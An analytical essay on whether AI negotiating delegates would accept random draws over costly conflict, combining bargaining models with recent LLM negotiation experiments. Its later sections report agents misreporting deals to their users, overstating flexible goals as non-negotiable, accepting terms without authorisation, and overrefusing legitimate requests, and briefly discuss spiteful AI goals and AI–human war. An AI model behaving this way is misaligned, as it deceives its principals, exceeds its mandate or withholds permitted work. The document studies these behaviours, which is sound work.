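Replacing just one of the humans can be enough to make a draw possible. If A's minister bargains in person and B sends a delegate that ignores blame, both will accept any draw that gives A a 60% to 80% chance of winning. The minister's fear of blame now works in A's favour, because it raises A's worst acceptable odds from 40% to 60%. Kalai and colleagues credit Schelling with the idea that an agent with irreversible instructions can serve as a commitment. A principal might therefore want a delegate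 that refuses most draws, in the hope of getting better odds. If both principals do this, there may again be no draw that both sides will accept.

An audience may also punish a bargainer for agreeing to a draw, even if she wins it. The Michigan court that reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin objected to the toss itself, whichever parent it favoured. Such an audience would penalise both bargainers, and a penalty of just over 20 on each would rule out every draw.

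Two ministers who each face a penalty of 50 are acting rationally when they fight, because no draw would leave both of them better off than fighting. A 60% draw would, however, leave each of their states 20 better off. Clifton and colleagues make the related argument that rational agents who fight over an indivisible stake are not acting inefficiently by their own standards. Whether an AI delegate would accept the draw depends on whose standards it uses.

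### Indirect evidence from AI agents

No published experiment appears to have offered AI delegates a draw in place of a costly fight, so the evidence is indirect. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game theory's predictions than people were. In one study, models with more reasoning ability came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If that pattern held for draws, capable delegates would take the 60% draw. But players can divide the prize in the ultimatum game, and the review found no comparison of models and people in the type of contest Kimbrough and colleagues used, where both sides lose their bids whoever wins.

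*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It has language models play repeated conflict games and records their private reasoning as well as their decisions to attack or hold back. Researchers could add a binding lottery to a design like this and vary the blame for losing it. The recorded reasoning might then help show whether an agent that refused the lottery was thinking about the odds, its instructions or its principal's voters.

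Current agents may also struggle to find the right odds. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests language-model agents that can write contracts with each other, and reports that they do poorly when the parties' positions are unequal. Weighted lotteries are most useful when positions are unequal.

### A delegate that serves its principal faithfully

A delegate may have no voters of its own, but its principal often does. If A's minister is the principal and expects to lose her office over a lost draw, a faithful delegate has to count the whole penalty. It would then refuse every draw that B could accept, even if it had no dislike of chance. If it ignored the penalty and agreed to a fair coin toss, the minister's average payoff would be 50 − 25 = 25, compared with 40 from the fight, and she could reasonably complain that her delegate had served her badly.

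I think this objection is correct if the minister is the principal, but weaker if the state is. A fair coin is worth 50 to A's public, 10 more than the fight, and much of the penalty falls on the minister alone, since someone else gets her office if she loses it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, mentions the theory that leaders sometimes start wars to distract from trouble at home, as some scholars think Argentina's did in the Falklands in 1982. If leaders can gain from wars that harm their countries, a minister could presumably also lose from a settlement that helps her country.

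Part of the penalty may still be harm to the public. A lost draw could cause riots or leave the country with a weak government. If voters hate drawing lots for a shrine, a delegate working for them can't simply dismiss that either. If half of the penalty on each side is harm to the public, the delegates should count 25, and the acceptable draws run from 52% to 64%. The harder problem is that the minister normally writes the delegate's instructions. A delegate will count only the public's share of the penalty if someone else, perhaps parliament, sets its mandate, or if the minister puts the public's interest before her own.

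Principals sometimes have good reason to give a delegate goals that differ from their own. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents the surrogate goal of preventing someone from burning money, with the same weight as preventing harm to their principal. An opponent could then threaten to burn its own money instead of threatening the principal, who would suffer less if the opponent carried out the threat. Fine-tuning (further training of the model) and scaffolding (extra software around it) worked better than simple prompts. Similar methods might produce a delegate that gives blame less weight than the minister does. But the minister has less reason to want such a delegate, because a surrogate goal protects the principal, whereas giving blame less weight may help the public at her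 expense.

### When the loser can still fight

A delegate's consent to a lottery does little to settle a dispute if its principal still has an army and can ignore the result. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the commitment device makes the player's move, but A's delegate only negotiates, and A's government decides afterwards whether to attack.

However, a draw can be worth trying even if it might not hold. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which discusses deals that rival powers might make before advanced AI transforms the economy, points out that both sides can accept some risk of a deal collapsing if the deal is attractive enough. In the shrine example, suppose that the loser honours a 60% draw with probability r, and that otherwise the two sides fight on the same terms as before. Without a blame penalty, the draw is worth

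40 + 20r to A, and 20 + 20r to B.

Both gain from trying it whenever r is above zero.

Blame makes an unreliable draw much less attractive, because a minister who loses the draw and then fights anyway may still face the penalty for having agreed to it. Together, the two bargainers gain 40r on average from holding the draw and lose K, so they can both accept some draw only if K is no more than 40r. If losers honour the result half the time (r = 0.5), a penalty of more than 20 rules out every draw. Weaker enforcement lowers the penalty needed to rule out every draw, so a delegate that ignores blame would help most where enforcement is poor.

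The calculation also assumes that a failed draw leaves both sides as strong as they were before it. If A had withdrawn its troops to show good faith, B might do better by attacking than it would have at the start, so trying a lottery would be a real risk for A. The assumption is more likely to hold for some firms. If two companies' delegates already control a disputed internet domain and a court would enforce their contract, the loser can do little to resist the result.

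### When a fixed share is possible

A delegate that prefers a lottery to a fight may still prefer a fixed share to either. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of winning a decisive lead through advanced AI. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If 1 unit scores 0 and 10,000 units score 4, the gamble's average score is 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each side would therefore prefer an even split, which would give it 5,000.

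The gamble in this example is a race for dominance, but each side would also value an agreed draw with the same odds and prizes at only 100 certain units. The race causes no extra losses here, so replacing it with a draw would gain nothing, and all the benefit comes from sharing. In the shrine dispute, sharing is impossible, and the draw's benefit comes from avoiding the losses that fighting would cause.

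Sharing may also suit sides of very different strength. In Forethought's example, both powers prefer an even split to the race as long as each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. In the shrine example, risk-neutral sides both prefer a fair coin to fighting only when A's chance of winning the fight is between 30% and 70%. The comparison is rough because the examples make different assumptions about risk and cost, but it shows why strongly risk-averse parties would look for a way to share before considering a lottery.

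This objection gives a delegate no reason to fight, but it makes lotteries less important. If Fearon is right that domestic politics makes many stakes indivisible, a delegate without an audience could accept a draw for the shrine, but it could also accept the turn-taking or payments that a politician could not defend. A payment of 40 from A to B would give both sides what the 60% draw gives them on average, without any risk. A could pay in instalments so that B had a reason to keep the peace. An AI with no audience might therefore be more willing than a minister to accept a lottery, but less likely to need one.

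### An AI with goals of its own

Clifton and colleagues write about AI systems that are parties to a dispute and pursue their own goals, and their argument fits these systems better than it fits delegates. An AI system that wants the shrine for itself has no minister whose career it must protect. Unless other agents would punish it for losing a draw, K is zero and it should accept the wide range of odds in the bottom row of the table.

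Other obstacles may be larger for such a system. Goldstein considers a war between humanity and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there would be no earlier wars to learn from. They would therefore struggle to agree on the odds for a lottery. He also expects AI systems to grow stronger quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps. A system that lost a lottery today could hope to win a war next year, so people would have little reason to trust its promise to accept the result.

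An AI system might also want to harm the other side. Clifton and colleagues warn that training could favour spite if it rewards agents for beating their opponents and not simply for doing well. Suppose each side in the shrine dispute counts a loss to the other as a gain half that size for itself. The range of draws that both accept then narrows from 40–80% to about 53–67%. If each side values the other's loss as highly as its own gain, only the 60% draw remains, and neither side prefers it to fighting, because the damage to the enemy fully makes up for the cost of the fight. If they are any less spiteful, both still prefer some draws to fighting.

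Delegates can get into needless fights without having hostile goals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the series that includes the essay by Clifton and colleagues, considers how AI systems that try to do what their overseers want could still enter conflicts that the overseers would not endorse. A delegate might turn down the 60% draw because it wrongly believed that A's voters would never forgive it. A would still lose 20 on average by fighting, even though the delegate was loyal and did not dislike chance.

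## How does a principal's attitude to chance get into an AI delegate?

If A's delegate turns down the 60% draw because it misjudges what the voters would forgive, some of that judgment may come from the language model's general training, which happened before A was involved. The minister supplies the rest. She can write instructions, give the delegate a record of her past choices, or look at several possible delegates and send the one whose habits suit her. She can also stay in the conversation and approve the terms herself, which Pan and colleagues found changes how agents bargain.

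### Written instructions

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Neither side gained anything if they failed to agree. Each participant wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. The bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 their agents won. Since everyone had the same goal and the same facts, outcomes should have varied only because of randomness in the language model's output.

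In *Agentic Interactions*, his notes on a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) reports that 73% of the variation in AI agents' outcomes depended on who had written their instructions. The writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17%, and differences between the instructions explained 63%. These shares overlap because different people write different instructions. The agents had no information about the writers, so any influence of those characteristics must have come through the wording. Switching to a better model made little difference.

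*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, compares 299 people in the experiment with agents with 304 who bargained for themselves. It reports that the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents, which makes the standard deviation only about 8% higher. eLLMo sells simulated buyers and has a commercial interest in the result. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) is more cautious and describes the spread as, "if anything", greater. The safer conclusion is that using the same model for everyone did not make the outcomes more alike.

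Some patterns reversed when people delegated to agents. According to eLLMo, women who bargained for themselves did worse than men as sellers, while agents instructed by women did better than agents instructed by men. Bronevetsky also reports this reversal of the gender gap. A principal's traits can therefore affect a delegate without making it behave as the principal would. For example, a minister who dislikes chance might write pages of instructions about avoiding needless risk, and her delegate might then accept a random draw because war would be riskier.

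By eLLMo's figures, deals between agents also split the $4,000 equally less often than deals between people (about 14% compared with about 35%). In *Alex Imas*, an interview for the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, Imas says that agents did not use norms such as splitting the difference unless someone told them to. A few participants told their agents to propose an even split at the end, and those agents did so.

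This matters for draws because the custom against settling disputes by lot is mostly unwritten. A foreign minister knows without being told that she can't settle a dispute over a shrine by coin toss. If her instructions don't mention the custom, her delegate may not follow it. But the delegate may also be slow to suggest a coin toss, since even odds are the closest thing to splitting the difference when the stake can't be divided.

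Writing the custom down can also cause problems. Suppose the minister writes, "Do not gamble with the shrine." Read literally, this rules out the draw but allows war, even though war is a worse gamble and so defeats the instruction's purpose. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the general problem that instructions never cover every case and the principal cannot see what objective the model will pursue in the cases they leave out.

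Vague wording can also change which odds a delegate will accept. In the earlier example where both bargainers count a blame penalty of 25, they can agree on any draw that gives A between a 52% and a 64% chance. If A's minister asks for "clearly favourable odds" and her delegate takes this to mean two chances in three, which is more than B will accept, the two sides will fight, even though the minister would have been happy with 60%.

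Interviewing a principal can uncover some of what she forgets to write down. Before Project Deal, Anthropic had its model Claude interview each participant about prices, items and negotiating style, and Anthropic built each agent's instructions from the answers. An interviewer could ask the minister whether she would rather lose the shrine in a random draw or in a war, though she might not want her answer on record.

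### Records of past choices

A delegate could instead learn from what its principal has done. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant chose one money lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote an AI agent a description of their preferences. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the choices and another received only the description. Both then predicted what the same person would choose in 13 new pairs. Participants had a reason to write carefully because an agent's pick could determine their bonus.

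| What the agent had to go on | Later choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own description | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference between 71% and 74% is statistically reliable but small. The agent that knew nothing about the person achieved most of this accuracy. Compared with that agent, the written description removed about a sixth of the errors, and the full set of choices removed about a quarter. The remaining errors may be hard to remove because people are not fully consistent, as the voucher experiment by Dwenger and colleagues suggests. In Ellis and Huang's data, a standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the AI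 agent.

Descriptions did worse because people found them hard to write. People's descriptions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude, which wrote more about expected value. Two choices did as well as a person's own description when the choices came from the harder questions.

Some people were harder to represent than others. In expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, people weight the value they place on each outcome by its probability. Take someone who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If we divide both probabilities by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and under the theory this person should still choose the $30. Many people switch to the $40. They seem to put a special value on certainty, and neither of the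 new options is certain.

Ellis and Huang gave each participant four chances to show this kind of reversal or a related one, in either direction. A quarter of participants showed none, and for them the two agents did about equally well. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the written description and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. One explanation is that the preferences of people who show reversals take more words to describe, while a choice reflects the whole preference.

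A principal who dislikes chance should be hard to represent for a similar reason. Expected-utility theory considers only outcomes and their probabilities, so it can account for a dislike of the draw itself only if we count losing by lot as a different outcome from losing by war. If people find it hard to describe their attitude to ordinary risk, they will probably find it even harder to say how much worse it would be to lose by lot than by war.

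### Why a record of gambles is a poor guide to draws

Ellis and Huang measured attitudes to risk, which an agent could learn perfectly without learning anything about aversion to chance. In most of their questions, people chose between two lotteries. No question offered a choice between a lottery and another procedure with the same odds, so someone who hated settling disputes by lot had no way to show it.

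On the easiest questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent given the choices predicted 99% of people's answers and the agent given the description predicted 95%, presumably because nearly everyone took the better lottery. The shrine draw is plainly better than the war in the same way. A delegate would accept the draw if it treated the dispute as another pair of lotteries, but it may not do so when the choice is between a random draw and a war.

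The people in the experiment were also choosing for themselves and risking only a bonus. They earned $12 on average, of which $5 was guaranteed. They didn't need an opponent's consent, and no one was going to ask why they had left the result to luck. A minister's record would be more relevant, but politicians hardly ever receive an offer to settle by lot. The record would contain negotiations, court cases and perhaps wars, with no draws accepted or refused. A delegate couldn't tell from it whether the minister dislikes draws, fears her voters or has never considered the idea.

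The delegate might copy the pattern anyway. Suppose that for thirty years A's ministers have avoided anything that looked like a lottery because newspapers would have ridiculed them. A delegate trained on their decisions could learn to avoid lotteries without learning the reason, and then refuse one in a confidential commercial dispute that no newspaper will report. I think this is the most likely way for an AI delegate to end up with what looks like a dislike of chance itself, even though its principals only feared blame.

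A clear instruction might correct this, but how well it works could depend on the model. When the models had both a person's description and their past choices, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the description 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the minister permits draws in writing but also hands over thirty years of files that record none, two delegates could decide differently from the same material.

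A principal may not notice which delegate represents her better. Ellis and Huang asked people to choose between an agent given their choices and an agent given their description. Among those for whom it mattered which agent they picked, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than guessing.

### When people ask a delegate for something else

Even if both routes worked perfectly, a delegate could differ from its principal, because people may not want a copy of themselves. In the podcast interview, Imas describes an ongoing study in which people have their preferences measured and then set the preferences of an agent that will face the same choices. He reports that people give the agent the preferences they would like to have, for example by making it more patient than they are.

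This could push a minister either way. She might dislike the idea of a coin toss at first but decide on reflection that it is better than a war, and give her delegate that considered view. Keren and Teigen's students rated the coin more highly once they could compare two versions of the hospital story, which suggests that reflection can make people more willing to accept chance. But she might equally want to be someone who never leaves a serious matter to luck, and give her delegate a stricter rule than she would follow herself.

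De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found in 2018 that people became fairer when they acted through an agent. In the ultimatum game, people who programmed an agent to play for them made higher offers and were less willing to accept unfair ones than people who played directly. Asking people to decide in advance, with no agent involved, also made them fairer, so the effect may come from planning ahead rather than from handing the decision to a machine. The same researchers later found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would have as drivers. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar tendency in a game where a group faces a shared loss.

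Principals who care more about fairness would not always make it easier to agree on a random draw. If A would win 80% of fights, a fair coin offers A too little. If B's principal had decided in advance that only even odds were fair and told the delegate to refuse anything less, the result would be a war worth nothing to B on average.

Other evidence shows people using delegates to do things they would be less comfortable doing openly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do.

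A minister may be as reluctant to be seen ordering a random draw as ordering someone to cheat, even though a draw is not cheating. She could tell her delegate to "find a settlement that avoids war" and leave it to suggest a lottery, whereas a form with a box marked "accept a coin toss" would make her take a position. If the comparison with cheating holds, delegates with broad goals should accept more draws than delegates with detailed rules, even when the same minister instructs both. It would hold only if a vague instruction protects her, which depends on whom people blame afterward.

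The findings on fairness and on cheating are compatible, because deciding in advance can make people consider what they would be willing to defend, while vague instructions can let them avoid defending anything. In both cases, the delegate's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what the principal would have done in person.

### Delegates chosen because they refuse

A principal can also choose a delegate for its character. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could appoint another person to decide how much to give away on their behalf. They tended to appoint those who gave least, and donations fell. Similarly, a minister who doesn't want to refuse to draw lots herself could send a delegate that she knows will refuse.

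A principal might irreversibly instruct her delegate to refuse settlement by chance even if she has nothing against chance, since irreversible instructions can serve as a commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling added that the other side must be able to see the instructions. He also suggested sending an agent with interests of its own, such as an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver because it has to protect its reputation for later cases. A company that supplied the same AI negotiator to many governments would be in a similar position.

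In the shrine dispute, a delegate that refuses every draw gains nothing for A. With no draw or payment on offer, B fights, and A gets less than it would from any draw it would accept. Refusing every draw can help A only when B is too weak to fight. Suppose A would win a war 85% of the time. Fighting would then leave B worse off by 5 on average, so B would rather walk away. If A's minister came in person, B might still hold out for a small chance in a draw, knowing that she would prefer an 85% draw to a war. If A instead sends a delegate that cannot accept a draw, B has no reason to hold out, and A gets the whole shrine.

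When the sides are closer in strength, A does better with a delegate that accepts draws but demands very good odds. In the original case, where A would win 60% of fights, suppose each side can send a flexible delegate or a stubborn one. Two flexible delegates agree on a draw that gives A a 60% chance. A's stubborn delegate refuses any draw that gives A less than a 75% chance, and B's refuses any draw that gives A more than a 45% chance. A flexible delegate accepts either demand because the draw is still better for its side than fighting.

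| | B's delegate is flexible | B's delegate is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **A's delegate is flexible** | 60 to A, 40 to B | 45 to A, 55 to B |
| **A's delegate is stubborn** | 75 to A, 25 to B | Fight: 40 to A, 20 to B |

If A sends a stubborn delegate, it gains 15 when B's delegate is flexible and loses 5 when B's is stubborn. A therefore does better with a stubborn delegate as long as it thinks the chance that B has sent one is below 75%. The same is true for B. In one equilibrium, each side sends a stubborn delegate 75% of the time, so they fight in 56% of cases. They do this even though neither principal minds a lottery, and both would do better if neither could send a stubborn delegate.

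Language models can take on this kind of character from their instructions alone. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all used the same model. Over roughly 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often but won less when they agreed, while dominant agents won more from the deals they made. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) gives larger totals for the competition, 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, and also identifies the strategy in the prompt as a main cause of the results. The agents bargained over things like chairs and leases, but the shrine presents a similar choice between a better chance of agreement and better terms.

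A delegate's stubbornness helps only if the other side believes in it. Fershtman and Kalai later examined delegation in which the opponent cannot see the delegate's instructions. If B can't see that A's delegate is stubborn and doesn't already expect it to be, B has no reason to make a better offer, and A only runs a greater risk of war. AI delegates make this problem harder in one respect, because B knows that a minister can rewrite a prompt in seconds. Training the refusal into the model would be more convincing, especially if B could inspect the model and be sure that A would use that version.

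The need for visibility suggests a way to tell a strategic refusal from an inherited one. A principal who limits a delegate to get better odds should make those limits public, since secret limits would not help. If a delegate refuses good draws even when the other side knows nothing about its instructions and has already made its final offer, bargaining advantage is a poor explanation. The refusal is more likely to come from the principal's own attitude, from fear of blame or from something the model learned in training.

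## Do AI delegates bargain harder when the people they represent are present?

A minister can leave her AI delegate to bargain alone or stay in touch with it during the talks. If AI delegates bargain harder when the people they represent are present, her presence alone could make her delegate more likely to refuse to settle the dispute by chance.

The closest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who had AI agents play the same negotiations with and without a user (the person an agent represents). Their main comparison covers 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight language models from four developers.

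### The same negotiation with and without a user

In the version without a user, each agent's prompt contains its side's preferences, and the two agents bargain alone. In the version with a user, one side's agent has to ask the user for those preferences. Its prompt includes the line "A live user is available", but the user is played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The other side's agent still has no user and gets its preferences from its prompt.

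The user starts with a private message about what it wants, and the agent can ask questions. The two agents then take turns. On its turn, an agent can make an offer, accept the other side's latest offer or consult its user first. The user cannot see what the agents write to each other, so it depends on its agent's reports. If the agent accepts an offer, the deal still needs the user's consent, and if the user refuses, the bargaining continues. If the agents run out of turns, both sides get nothing, except in one game where they get a few points.

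The agents haggle over the price of a good or service in four of the games and split $100 in another. In the remaining two, they divide either camping supplies or a collection of books, hats and balls. The two sides value these items differently, so a trade can help both.

Pan and colleagues measured payouts, how much each agent demanded at the start, and how much it conceded with each later offer. They also counted how often an agent hardened its user's preferences, which means telling the other side that a flexible wish was a fixed requirement. They included cases where an agent described a fallback or last resort as impossible or beyond its authority. That matters here because a minister who allows a draw at all would probably allow it only as a last resort.

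The researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the transcripts for hardening and for six kinds of misconduct, such as misreporting an offer to the user or inventing a deadline. One researcher also labelled 20 negotiations by hand, and these labels mostly matched the model's. But 20 is a small sample for behaviour that often occurs in only a few per cent of runs.

### Better prices and firmer demands

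Agents earned more on average when they had a user, by 13.7% of the highest average payout that either side reached in the game.

| Game | Change in payout with a user |
|---|---|
| Sale of one item | +35.8% |
| Splitting $100 | +25.9% |
| Service contract | +19.2% |
| Bicycle sale | +12.4% |
| Car sale | +1.4% |
| Camping supplies | +1.0% (not significant) |
| Books, hats and balls | −0.7% (not significant) |

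The percentage gain in the car sale is small partly because the seller's payout there is the whole price, while in the bicycle sale it is only the amount above $650. If the car sold for about $13,000, a gain of 1.4% would be about $180.

The user's presence produced a clear gain in five games, and in all of them a better price for one side is a worse price for the other. It made no clear difference in the two games where a trade can help both sides. Having the user present therefore seems to help an agent take a larger share, but not to find agreements that leave both sides better off, such as a random draw for the shrine.

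Agents with a user also conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. This is weaker evidence of tough bargaining than it appears, because they also made more offers (5.0 on average, against 2.9 without a user). At those averages, the same total concession of 20 works out to about 5 per step with a user and 10.5 without one. Opening demands were higher on average with a user, but they were lower in one game and not clearly different in two others.

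Hardening rose from 2.92% of negotiations to 17.35%. In one case, the user called its goal "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side the goal was "non-negotiable". Longer negotiations give an agent more chances to harden a goal, but they cannot explain most of the rise. If every offer carried the same risk of hardening, an increase from 2.9 offers to 5.0 would raise the rate to only about 5%.

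A better explanation may be that agents without a user had fewer flexible wishes to present as firm. In the simple sale, the seller's agent has a prompt stating that the item cost 40 to make and that more profit is better, but it has no target to exaggerate. Live users give their agents more of these wishes by setting targets and suggesting fallback positions.

Hardening had almost no relation to payouts. An agent could call a price non-negotiable and lower it on the next turn, and the other side had no better option than to keep bargaining. In the shrine dispute, a false refusal could provoke an attack. Suppose A's minister would accept a 60% draw as a last resort, but her delegate tells B that A will never draw lots. If B believes this and attacks, A gets 40 on average instead of the 60 the draw would have given it.

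### Users who left everything to the agent

To separate the effect of the user's presence from that of the user's advice, Pan and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, a passive user repeated its private preferences verbatim in its first reply, then answered every question with "I'll leave it to you" and approved every deal. In the other, the user gave real advice before the bargaining began and was passive from then on.

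| User | Change in payout | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | not possible | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Advice at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Advice throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The payout gain disappeared without advice, and advice at the start restored about half of it. So the agents got better prices because of what users told them. In one published transcript, the simulated user tells its agent which supplies to demand, which to concede first and which facts to keep secret.

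The user did not have to be more capable than the agent for its advice to help. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6% with a user that ran on the same model. The size of the gain did depend on which model played the user. When Pan and colleagues repeated the $100 game with three of the agent models, payouts rose by about 25% with Terra as the user and by about 11% with Claude Sonnet 5.

Misconduct depended less on advice. Agents misled or wrongly pressured a passive user in 8.6% of negotiations, about 60% of the rate with an active user. This rate has no baseline, because such misconduct requires a user. Compared with negotiations without a user, misconduct towards the other side rose by 1.1 percentage points with a passive user and 2.9 with an active one, so presence without advice accounts for a little over a third of a fairly small increase.

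Much of this misconduct consists of false statements about who offered what, and an agent holding two conversations has more to keep track of. The models also differed: with an active user, Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its negotiations, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%.

Some cases are harder to explain as confusion. One user told its agent to counter at $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 at once, then falsely told the user that the other side had held firm. It bargained less hard than its user wanted, which is the opposite of putting on a show of toughness.

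Pan and colleagues report results on hardening only for agents with a fully active user and agents with no user, so it is unknown whether the effect persists when the user is passive. Comparing agents with a passive user to agents with no user would be most useful, because both would work from much the same text about preferences, with no targets or tactics added by the user for the agent to exaggerate.

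### Are the agents responding to an audience?

Human negotiators relied more on pressure when their constituents could watch them. Pan and colleagues ran further variants on part of the experiment with four of the models, and the results count against the same effect in AI delegates, at least for payouts. In that part of the experiment, an ordinary active user raised payouts by 24.0%.

The gain was still 22.5% when agents could close a deal without the user's consent, which suggests that they were not bargaining harder to win the user's approval. The gain also did not grow when the user could read everything the agents wrote to each other (22.2%), although this is weaker evidence if the agents did not know that the user was reading.

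In the main comparison, agents with a user had to ask for preferences that agents without one found in their prompts. Another variant removed this difference by also giving agents with a user the preferences in their prompts, and the gain was 24.2%. How agents received the preferences therefore does not explain the higher payouts. It could still explain the harder bargaining, because Pan and colleagues did not report that measure for this variant.

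Removing the consent step did reduce misconduct towards users, from 13.4% to 4.3%. Pan and colleagues note that an agent describes the deal to its user when it asks for consent, so removing the step also removes a chance to misdescribe it. A minister who approves a draw based on her delegate's summary could be misled about the odds. Access to the transcript may not protect her, because misconduct was no lower (13.9%) when users had it.

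The experiment could not have put much pressure on the agents. Users could reject a deal, but they could not dismiss the agent, they had no office to lose, and no public could punish anyone. The main comparison also had a user present on only one side, whereas two governments in dispute over a shrine would probably each have a minister present.

None of the games offered or needed a random draw to reach a settlement. A bicycle cannot be divided, but its price can be set anywhere in a range, so the agents always had something to split. If they failed to agree, they lost the deal, but no fight followed.

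A minister's fear of blame could still influence her delegate through her advice, since agents in the experiment acted on what users told them and sometimes overstated it. If she says during the talks that she would hate to lose the shrine by lot, her delegate may tell B that drawing lots is out of the question.

### Loyalty, mandates and consent

A delegate might also refuse a draw because it is overcautious in general. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested how well 13 models serve a principal while another party presses them for secrets or concessions. Nine models failed in at most about a fifth of cases. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, mostly by refusing legitimate requests and seldom by giving something away. They often refused such requests even without instructions to guard the principal's interests. Pan and colleagues adapted three of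 their games from this test.

An observer could easily mistake this kind of refusal for a dislike of chance. Offering the same delegate a payment equal in value to the lottery would help to distinguish the two, since a model that also refuses the payment is probably not objecting to chance.

Li and Shi also wrote seven rules meant to make agents more loyal. Under one, the agent holds conditional permissions in reserve instead of offering them at the start. This makes sense for permission to pay another $50, but it could backfire for permission to settle by a draw. If both ministers allow a draw as a last resort and neither delegate mentions it, neither side learns that the other would agree.

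Another rule tells the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims are bargaining tactics. In a test of 12 cooperative requests from the principal, agents with these rules refused nine because they mistook the principal for the other party. A label identifying who the agent was talking to cut the refusals to three.

Making an agent tougher can also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but worse at negotiating.

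Delegates can also agree to too much. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) gave each agent a mandate with two thresholds. The agent could accept an offer above the upper threshold on its own, had to ask its principal about an offer between the two, and could never accept one below the lower threshold. In 30% of situations, the principal raised the lower threshold partway through. For the shrine, A's minister might let her delegate accept any draw with odds of 65% or better, require it to ask about odds between 50% and 65%, and rule out anything worse.

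Liu tested 17 open-weight models. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Agents accepted terms or shared documents without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of agreements met the old limit but not the new one. A delegate could therefore accept a random draw that its minister never approved, and whether the agreement would bind her is a legal question.

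Most of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they went below it. In Liu's test, the other party then offers exactly that limit and refuses to offer more. If A's delegate revealed that A would accept a draw with as little as a 40% chance of winning, B could insist on those odds, and A would gain nothing compared with fighting.

Liu's models were fairly small and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the leading commercial models may do better. Liu tried a software check on binding steps with one model, and it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements. A government could use a similar check to forbid random draws or set minimum odds, whatever the model tends to do.

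### When a person can overrule the AI

Pan and colleagues simulated the principal, as did Liu. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people played the principal. They traded chips in groups of three, with access to an AI adviser in one game, a coach in another and a delegate in a third. All three assistants ran on the same model. Asked which they would want again, 44% of participants chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate.

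Yet of the three kinds of help tested, only the delegate seemed to raise a group's total gains. Groups with access to it achieved about 62% of the possible maximum, compared with about 54% for earlier groups without AI. The difference is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing all three. The model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice.

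The researchers think the adviser helped less because people filtered its ideas. In games with the adviser, trades that began with AI help created about 20% more joint value than trades people proposed alone. But people often changed or ignored the advice and returned to the cautious swaps that players make without AI.

A minister with a veto could filter out a draw in the same way. Her delegate might recommend a 60% draw as better than fighting, and she might reject it on the grounds that governments do not settle disputes like that. The delegate's attitude to chance would then make no difference. This fits Pan and colleagues' results, where users improved their own side's share but did not clearly help in the games with mutual gains. Principals who stay involved may be better at increasing their own share than at accepting an unfamiliar arrangement that benefits both sides.

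### An experiment with a draw

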